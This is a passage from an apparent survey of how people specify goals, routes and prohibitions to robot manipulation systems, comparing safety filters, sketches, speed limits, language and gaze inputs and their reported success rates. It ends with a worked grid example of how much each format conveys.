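| Exact positions, one fixed zone | 96.0% |
| Exact positions, any zone | 98.8% |
| Images, one fixed zone | 90.8% |
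| Images, any zone (AnySafe) | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 83.6% |

Being able to change the zone did not make the filter less safe. The car still entered the zone in 7.6% of runs, although α was only 0.005. This rate can exceed α because the calibration guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not the learned value function, the safety policy or the world model's predictions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that δ would also be the right threshold for a perfect value function, then assume that the learned function's errors are small.

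The filter also misclassified some states. Its false-positive rate was 8.2%, which is presumably the share of unsafe states that it classed as safe. "Positive" seems to mean safe, because the published precision and recall imply that about 78% of the test states were positive.

Recalibration can change the size of the zone without retraining. For radii of 30, 40 and 50 cm, the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 38, 48 and 57 cm. These averages are all outside the zone, but the car still entered it in 8% to 12% of runs.

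In the real-world experiment, a person remotely controlled a Franka arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of them random movements. The projector required 300 labelled recordings, and the calibration, with α = 0.1, required another 4,000 labelled images. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions, then replayed the same commands with the filter on. Less than 2% of the time, the chocolates came closer than the threshold allowed.

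AnySafe also succeeded more often than a set of three older filters, each trained for one fixed region. This comparison favours AnySafe, because the older set had to assign every photograph to one of its three regions. When the photograph showed a place between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the older filters did. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 made AnySafe intervene earlier and leave more space.

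### One picture for many bad outcomes

In the sweeping experiment, the similarity labels depended only on where the chocolates lay, so each photograph represented a place. A spill is harder to specify with a photograph. A user who photographs an overturned glass in a puddle probably wants to forbid any spill, but the photograph shows only one, with the glass in a particular spot. A projector trained on positions could treat an upright glass in that spot as a close match and a spill at the other end of the table as harmless.

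A projector trained to compare whether glasses are upright would suit this user better, but someone would have to label images to train it. The labels therefore determine which outcomes count as similar, and the user can't change this by taking a different photograph.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the photograph resembles images from the world model's training, so forbidding a spill would probably require training recordings that contain spills. The rule against carrying the mug over the glass is also awkward to express with a photograph, because a photograph shows the mug at one height and the rule applies at every height.

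### Borders drawn on the floor

With a drawn zone, the user marks the whole forbidden area instead of giving one example. Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, let people draw borders for a household robot by moving a laser pointer across the floor. A border has three parts:

- a chain of points, which either forms a closed shape or divides the room, with its ends extended to the walls
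- a seed point, which shows which side of the border the rule applies to
- an occupancy probability for that side, always 100% in this study

A program marks the area to avoid as occupied in the robot's map, so the ordinary route planner plans around it as it would a piece of furniture.

Fifteen people drew borders to keep the robot out of a room, to keep it off a carpet, and to confine it to a dirty corner. They did each task once with only the robot's camera and once with ceiling cameras, a screen and voice commands as well. A hidden operator carried out the voice commands. The extra equipment made the process 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast. The success rate was 91.1% with each method, and all eight failures in the 90 runs involved the seed point, which marks the side of the border the robot must avoid. Such a mistake can reverse the rule, so that a robot meant to stay off the carpet is allowed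 to drive only on it.

Sprute and colleagues measured accuracy with the same ratio of areas used for PEEK's masks, where 1 means the drawn and intended zones match perfectly. With the extra equipment, the median was 0.97 for the room, 0.86 for the carpet and 0.88 for the corner. For a carpet of 2 × 1.25 m, a score of 0.86 corresponds to a border about 6 cm too far out on every side. An error of that size hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but a mug carried past a glass may clear it by only 6 cm.

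### Permitted regions drawn on an image

*Teaching Robots Where To Go And How To Act With Human Sketches* (Sun, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes Spatial Diagrammatic Instructions, in which the user outlines regions on a camera image. A depth camera gives the 3D position of each enclosed pixel, and a small network learns the probability that a given point lies in the region.

They use these regions to decide where a four-legged robot with an arm should stand. The user outlines the places the arm should reach, such as two tabletops, and the part of the floor where the robot may stand. A program searches for the position from which the arm can reach as much as possible. Whenever a search step leaves the permitted floor area, the program moves the position back to the line where the network's probability is 0.95, even if the arm could reach more from outside.

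In simulation, the arm could reach 30%, 50%, 78% and 62% of the marked places in four scenes, compared with 2%, 3%, 70% and 15% for a method that averages many workable positions. These figures measure the choice of position, not safety. The permitted region restricts only where the robot stands, not how it gets there or how its arm moves. Sun and colleagues do not handle instructions that change over time and leave them to future work.

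Drawing the region where the robot may move can protect objects that the user forgot to mark as obstacles. If the user forbids only the area around a glass, the robot may still hit a laptop. Restricting the robot to a clear corridor from the mug to the tray protects the glass and the laptop as long as the robot and the mug stay inside it, but prevents the robot from using equally good routes elsewhere.

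The program also ignores height when it checks the permitted floor area. Ignoring height would suit the mug task too. An outline around the foot of the glass would become a column extending up from the table, and forbidding it would rule out both touching the glass and passing over it.

### A speed limit that tightens near the zone

A filter that acts only when the robot reaches the edge of a zone has to stop it abruptly. In *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities*, Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018) instead use a speed limit that tightens gradually as the robot nears the zone. They developed it for operations through the nose and deep in the brain, where instruments 3 to 4 mm thick share a space 2 to 3 cm wide. The surgeon sees little more than the instrument tips, so the shafts can collide out of view.

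Let d be the distance to the protected object, d_min the margin to keep, v the speed of approach and η a gain that sets how sharply the robot must slow down. The limit is

v ≤ η (d − d_min)

At 10 cm from the object, with a margin of 4 cm and a gain of 2 per second, the limit on approach speed is 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 cm per second. It falls to 6 cm per second at 7 cm and to zero at 4 cm. If the tool gets as close as 3 cm, the limit is −2 cm per second, so the tool has to retreat at 2 cm per second or faster.

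A robot that always approaches at the limit is 6e^(−2t) cm from the margin after t seconds. After one second it is 4.8 cm from the object, and in theory it never quite reaches 4 cm.

The limit applies only to movement towards the object, so the tool can still move past at full speed. It can also apply to any part of the robot, so in the mug example it could keep the forearm away from the glass, which a sketch of the gripper's path can't do.

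The rule also covers moving objects, because v is the speed at which the gap closes. If the glass slides towards the robot at 5 cm per second, the robot may move towards the glass at no more than 7 cm per second, which keeps the total within the permitted 12. The system therefore has to track or estimate the object's velocity. Marinho and colleagues tested the method on real robot arms, including in a 3D-printed model of a head, and report that it prevented collisions with the surroundings and between the arms.

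Evaluating the inequality requires the shape and position of every protected object. If the system's estimate of the glass's position is off by 3 cm, a 4 cm margin may shrink to 1 cm. The controller also assumes low accelerations, which are normal in microsurgery, so a fast household arm might overshoot.

### Prohibitions in words

A user could name the glass instead of drawing a zone around it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that accepts sentences such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The filter is separate because adding such a sentence to a vision-language-action model's instruction can have little effect on the model's actions. It learns a value function much like AnySafe's, but receives the sentence and two camera images, encoded by part of π0.5.

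They tested it in simulation with a scripted controller that ignores obstacles. The table gives results from 50 scenes per task. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter | Runs with a forbidden collision | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a block | None | 76% | 100% |
| Move a block | With camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Move a block | With exact positions | 46% | 60% |
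| Wipe a table | None | 84% | 62% |
| Wipe a table | With camera images | 72% | 6% |
| Wipe a table | With exact positions | 48% | 9% |

The filter reduced collisions, but many still occurred, and it often kept the arm from completing the task. Collisions remained common even with exact positions, so poor vision can't be the only cause. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. When two forbidden objects stood close together, steering away from one could make the arm hit the other.

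To check whether the filter responded to the name, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene and named only one. In the block task, the robot touched the unnamed object in 74% of the runs that headed for it, and the named object in 26% of the runs that headed for that one. For objects the filter hadn't been trained on, the rates were 60% and 52%, so the filter barely distinguished the named object from the unnamed one.

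During training, the simulator used exact distances to determine whether the robot had broken the rule. A real robot has no simulator to check this, so the researchers tested whether vision-language models could recognise violations in single images. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but missed 44% of the violations. Missing a violation is the more dangerous kind of error for a filter, though newer models may do better.

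Speed is another obstacle. The filter took about 220 milliseconds to find a safe action close to the proposed one, but the robot needs a new action every 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused while the filter ran. A simpler version of the filter took 43 milliseconds but usually completed fewer tasks.

A system could also translate the sentence into a zone first. Tabbara and colleagues mention earlier work on robot navigation in which a language model turns an instruction into a structured rule, a 3D vision system locates the objects, and a conventional controller enforces the rule. In the mug example, such a system could turn "the glass" into a tracked column and apply a speed limit around it. The limit would be exact, but the system could still misinterpret the sentence or locate the wrong glass.

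### Reasons, exceptions and moving objects

None of these filters is given the reason for a prohibition, which matters when circumstances change. The table shows how a prohibition meant to protect the full glass would apply after several changes. The first method in the table is a drawn zone, or a photograph compared by position as in the sweeping experiment.

| Change | What the user wants | Fixed zone or photograph | Speed limit around the tracked glass | "Avoid the glass" |
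| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone moves the glass | Protect it in its new place | Protects the old place | Follows the glass | Follows the glass if the filter recognises it |
| Someone drinks the water | Lift the ban | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Someone adds a full cup | Protect the cup too | Only if it is in the zone | No | Not reliably |
| The user asks for the glass | Allow the robot to pick it up | Blocks the grasp | Blocks the grasp | Blocks the grasp |

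The user could lift the ban by hand before asking for the glass, but would have to remember to restore it afterwards.

Sprute and colleagues suggest that an occupancy probability of 75% could one day mean that the robot should avoid an area unless it has to go there. This would indicate how strongly the user objects, but not when an exception is justified. A sentence could name the exception, as in "avoid the glass unless it is empty". Tabbara and colleagues' filter learned to avoid named objects from sentences of the form "avoid the [object]", so its training included no exceptions.

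## How much of the user's intent each format conveys

The table compares the main system in each of the ten cases by what it lets a user convey about the end, route and limits of a task. A dash means the specification contains nothing of that kind.

| Case | End | Route and manner | Limits | Left open | Supplied by | What holds the robot to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic object mask | Gripper at the marked object | – | – | Which part to touch, the rest of the scene | User names the object, detector marks it | Training reward |
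| Target point cloud (HACMan) | One object's pose | – | – | Other objects, grip, force | User poses the object for depth cameras | Training reward |
| Predicate goal (BEHAVIOR) | Relations between objects | – | Only as relations at the end | Exact positions, unnamed objects | People who write formulas | A check that scores the run |
| Goal sketch (RT-Sketch) | Rough arrangement of the drawn objects | – | – | What may happen to omitted objects | Person who draws | Imitation training |
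| Trajectory sketch (RT-Trajectory) | Where the gripper lets go | Gripper's path, grasp point | Only through the path | Hand orientation, force, reasons for bends | Person, video, code or image generator | Imitation training |
| Drawn correction (MolmoAct) | Where the gripper should go | Up to five points on the image | Only through the path | Depth, hand orientation | User, or the model itself | Imitation training |
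| Demonstration video (RoboReel) | Shown | Shown | Only by example | Which features matter | Person who performs the task | Imitation training |
| Chosen regions and path (PEEK) | Objects to act on, end of the path | Coarse gripper path | – | Anything the mask hides | Vision-language model, from a sentence | Imitation training, and a program that blacks out the rest |
| Coloured marks (CrayonRobo) | – | Contact point, gripper orientation, first movement | – | How far to move, route between pictures | User or software | Training loss |
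| Photograph to avoid (AnySafe) | – | – | Similar scenes, at every moment | The task | User | A filter that replaces actions |

None of these inputs contains a reason that the robot could apply in a new situation. Only AnySafe has a separate program that checks the robot's actions and can replace them. PEEK's program also works independently of the policy, but it controls the policy's visual input, not the robot's actions. In the other cases, the robot follows the specification only as well as it has learned to, and in BEHAVIOR the robot may never receive the formula.

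The formats also differ in how much the user has to choose deliberately. Someone who writes ontop(mug, tray) has chosen every part of the formula, so every part probably matters to them, whereas someone who films themselves doing the task conveys a grasp, a speed and a route without having thought about most of them. In PEEK, a vision-language model makes some of these choices.

The table lists the information a perfect reader could get from each format. A real robot usually gets less, and a success rate doesn't show whether the format or the robot caused the failures.

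### Four goal formats and three pretrained networks

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) compared photographs, drawings and words as goals, without training a network on any of them. They recorded a simulated robot arm turning stove knobs and opening doors and a microwave in a kitchen. Random noise in the movements made some attempts fail. Given a goal, a pretrained network had to find recorded frames in which the robot had achieved it.

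For picture goals, the user supplies one picture from before the task and one from after it, such as a closed microwave and an open one. The score of a frame X_t is

cos( ψ(X_t) − ψ(X_0), ψ(G_f) − ψ(G_0) )

where ψ turns a picture into a list of numbers, X_0 is the first frame of the run, G_0 and G_f are the user's two pictures, and cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the recorded scene has changed in much the same way as the scene in the user's pictures.

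The table shows the share of the 25 highest-scoring frames that met the goal, averaged over six tasks. With randomly chosen frames, the share would be 11.4%.

| Goal | ResNet | MoCo | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of the same scene | 77.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Pictures from the internet | 29.9% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 24.8% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Words | – | – | 9.8% |

Pictures of the same scene gave the best results with every network, and words did worse than chance. A person told to "open the microwave" could easily pick out the right frames, so the sentence contains enough information, but CLIP failed to use it.

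The results for drawings also depend heavily on the network. For one door, 98% of the frames MoCo chose were right, while ResNet and CLIP chose no correct frames. For another door, CLIP scored 98% and the other two scored 0%. The drawings were the same for every network, so these differences come from the networks. Their ranking also varies. On real videos of people opening things, CLIP did only slightly better than chance, while ResNet and MoCo did much better.

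Pictures of the same scene had a further advantage because they matched the recorded frames in camera, furniture and lighting. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks with an obvious visible change, not goals that depend on an object's location. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well each format would convey where on the tray the mug should go.

### Missing information and poor reading

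Sundaresan and colleagues, who trained their policy on sketches, found the reverse in cluttered scenes and call the two results complementary.

The two results are compatible. A program can turn a photograph into a line drawing, as one did for RT-Sketch's training data, so the photograph contains at least as much information about the scene as a drawing made from it. A person's choice of what to leave out could add information about what matters, but RT-Sketch had little opportunity to learn from such choices. If the sketches still led to better runs, it was probably because the policy made better use of them.

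Let S(f, m) be the success rate with format f and reader m, and let S*(f) be the best rate that any reader could achieve with that format. Then

S(f, m) ≤ S*(f)

A high S(f, m) shows that the format conveys enough for the task, as long as the robot couldn't have guessed the task from the scene. A low S(f, m) could be due to either the format or the reader. Testing two formats therefore gives only a lower bound on how much each conveys, which isn't enough to tell which conveys more.

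An experimenter can separate the two causes by varying one and holding the other fixed. CrayonRobo's ablation varies the information by adding one mark at a time. *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings* (Hamm, 2026), a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, keeps the information the same and changes how it is expressed in the goal.

In Hamm's simulation, a robot arm moves two objects and a drawer. A program determines which predicates should hold at the end and expresses them both as a list of 9 to 12 zeros and ones, one for each predicate, and as a sentence, which CLIP turns into 512 numbers. Both versions of the policy share a frozen network that encodes the robot's state and actions, so they differ only in how they process the goal.

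The table gives success rates when the policy receives one goal for the whole task.

| Task | Sentence | List of predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer | 60% | 80% |
| Pick and place | 38% | 8% |
| Pick and place, then drawer | 35% | 0% |
| Push, then drawer | 43% | 15% |
| Drawer, then push | 68% | 72% |

The sentence averages 49% and the list 35%, although both state the same facts. When Hamm split the tasks into single skills and tested each separately, the difference shrank to between 3 and 10 percentage points. Hamm concludes that the encoding matters mainly when a goal combines several conditions.

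The design is useful, but the evidence is thin. The results come from one simulated setting and two starting models, and they use the best checkpoint from unstable training. The sentence may also have had an advantage, because Hamm trained policies on several wordings and took the best result, whereas a list of predicates has no wording to vary. The frozen network had also learned from goals encoded by CLIP. Hamm leaves open whether the difference would remain if the whole policy were trained from scratch on each encoding.

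The thesis also shows why a test with a pretrained network can mislead. CLIP did no better than chance at matching rendered scenes with the sentences describing them. These sentences would have seemed useless as goals in a test like the one by Cui and colleagues, yet policies trained on them succeeded in about half of their runs. Further training made CLIP roughly ten times better at the matching task but didn't make the policy more successful.

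The rule for counting successes can also distort a comparison. In one set of 50 runs with sentence goals, Hamm counted 29 successes. In five of the 21 failures, the robot had reached the goal according to the predicates, but the result failed the simulator's distance test. Counting these runs as successes would raise the success rate from 58% to 68%.

Hamm calls the five cases measurement artefacts. Another view is that the two tests accept different positions. The predicate for the larger object's position accepts anywhere in a quarter of the table, while the simulator's distance test has horizontal tolerances of only 6.5 to 8 cm. The predicate fits a user who wanted the object "over there", but someone who wanted it on a coaster would agree with the distance test.

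### Choosing the right object and finishing the task

A success rate also combines different kinds of failure. A robot can reach for the wrong mug, or reach for the right one and drop it. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores these separately.

In one system, the user wears glasses that track their gaze and says a keyword to select an object. A program finds the object's outline in the user's view, then looks for the most similar object in the robot's camera image and outlines it there. The written instruction is generic, such as "handover the outlined object". If the task depends on a particular part, such as a hammer's handle, the program also highlights the spot the user was looking at. The policy receives the marked image and a separate encoding of the object's position and appearance.

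Intent accuracy is the share of runs in which the robot reaches towards the intended object or part, and task success is the share in which it completes the task. Zuo and colleagues compared Gaze2Act with three policies that relied on words. GR00T received only the instruction and the camera image, while RoboGround and ControlVLA first used the instruction to find and mark the object. All four used the same base model on a humanoid robot.

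The table gives averages over ten tasks that required choosing among similar objects, with 50 trials per task. The last column is the second divided by the first, which assumes that every success began with a reach towards the right object.

| Policy | Intent accuracy | Task success | Success after choosing correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T | 33.6% | 24.2% | 72% |
| RoboGround | 60.6% | 44.6% | 74% |
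| ControlVLA | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68% |
| Gaze2Act | 93.0% | 89.0% | 96% |

Gaze2Act's 42.6-point lead over ControlVLA therefore comes partly from choosing the right object more often and partly from finishing the task more often after choosing correctly. If ControlVLA had chosen the right object as often as Gaze2Act but still finished only 68% of those runs, its success rate would have been about 63%. The remaining 26 points of the lead come from Gaze2Act's higher completion rate after a correct choice. If only overall success rates were reported, the whole lead would look like a better understanding of the user.

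Even the difference in intent accuracy doesn't necessarily come from a difference in information. The other policies received the most specific instruction possible for each scene, so the words should have identified the object. RoboGround chose the correct patterned cup in 96% of trials, slightly more often than Gaze2Act (92%), but the correct bread in only 36%, compared with 98% for Gaze2Act. "Croissant" and "cream bun" presumably identified the bread as clearly as a pattern identified a cup, so RoboGround probably had trouble finding the named bread in the image.

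When the user switched to a different cup mid-run, Gaze2Act succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 for RoboGround and 5 for ControlVLA. Zuo and colleagues don't report intent accuracy for this test, so it isn't clear how many of the 16 failures happened because the robot kept going for the first cup. They also acknowledge that people sometimes look at things they don't want the robot to handle.

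Intent accuracy measures only whether the robot chose the right object or part. A robot that reaches for the right mug but knocks over a glass on the way would count as accurate. RoboReel's end-state scoring would also miss the knocked-over glass, unless the task's test covered it.

### A specification as a choice among options

A more general measure has to cover ends, routes and limits together. One starting point is *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which describes how a robot can learn a reward r that assigns each trajectory a number reflecting how much the user likes it. The robot treats whatever the user does as a choice from a set of options, and infers which rewards would have made that choice a good one. The same account can be applied to goal formats.

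It has two ingredients. The choice set C contains everything the user could have given the robot, such as every sentence they could have said or every curve they could have drawn. The grounding function ψ turns each option into a trajectory. The probability that the user picks option c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over all options c in C, and β describes how reliably the user picks good options. If an option allows many trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. For a sentence, these are the trajectories that fit it, in other words its acceptance set.

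The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find out which rewards are likely. If the user never picks a worse option, this becomes a simple constraint. The choice rules out every reward r for which some other option would have been better:

r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a grid with a rug on it. If the user compares a path over the rug with one around it and picks the second, the choice rules out every reward that favours going on the rug. It conveys nothing about the destination, because both paths end in the same place. A demonstration of the second path does convey something about the destination, because the user could have demonstrated a path that ended elsewhere.

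The choice set also helps a robot interpret prohibitions, such as Jeon and colleagues' example "Do not go into the water". The robot could obey this by never moving, but a user who wanted it to stay still could have said so, and the fact that they didn't is evidence that they want it to move.

The same reasoning explains why a goal photograph is weak evidence of where the user wants the sheet of paper. The photograph shows where the paper lies, but a user with only a camera could not leave that out. If they could have masked the paper and chose not to, its position would be better evidence of what they want. The choice of format can also be informative. If the user could have written a sentence but took the trouble to draw a curve, the route probably matters to them.

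The weakness of this approach is that the robot usually has to guess the choice set. If a user doesn't know that the program has a mask tool, they never decided against using it, and a robot that assumes they did will draw the wrong conclusion about the paper.

### Twenty paths and one forbidden point

To see how much different specifications rule out, suppose a robot has to carry a mug from (0,0) to (3,3) on a grid, moving one step right or up at a time. There are 20 possible paths. The user forbids (1,1), where a glass stands. There are two ways to reach that point and six ways to continue from it to the goal, so this rules out 2 × 6 = 12 paths and leaves 8 that the user would accept.

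If a specification leaves n of the 20 paths, it conveys log₂(20/n) bits about the path. Each bit halves the number of possibilities.

| Specification | Paths left | Bits | Acceptable paths among those left | Acceptable paths ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of the mug at (3,3) | 20 | 0 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 8 |
| Ban on (1,1) | 8 | 1.3 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Drawing of one acceptable path | 1 | 4.3 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 8 |
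| Careless drawing through (1,1) | 1 | 4.3 | 0 of 1 | 8 of 8 |

The drawing of an acceptable path conveys over three times as many bits as the ban, partly because it rejects seven paths that the user would accept. If something blocks the drawn path, the robot has no alternative under the drawing but may still have several under the ban. The careless drawing conveys as many bits as the acceptable one, but the only path it allows is one the user forbids. The number of bits therefore measures how specific a specification is, not how well it matches the user's wishes.

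A drawn path, like a detour in a video, is weak evidence of a ban. Suppose that half of all users forbid (1,1) and draw one of the 8 acceptable paths at random, while the others draw any of the 20 at random. A drawing would then provide on average only 0.4 bits about whether the user forbids the point. Asking the user directly would provide 1 bit. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should ask for the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative about the reward.

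The result also depends on whether the robot follows its specification. Suppose one policy receives the drawing of an acceptable path, follows it in 80% of runs and otherwise picks one of the 20 paths at random. It violates the ban in 0.2 × 12/20 = 12% of runs. A second policy receives only the ban, always obeys it and picks one of the 8 remaining paths at random.

| Measure | Policy with the drawing | Policy with the ban |
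| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches (3,3) | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the drawn path | 81% | 12.5% |
| Takes a path the user accepts | 88% | 100% |

Task success doesn't distinguish the two policies, and the one that sometimes hits the glass scores better on closeness to the drawing. An experimenter needs to know which point the user forbids to calculate the last row, and neither the drawing nor the final scene shows it.
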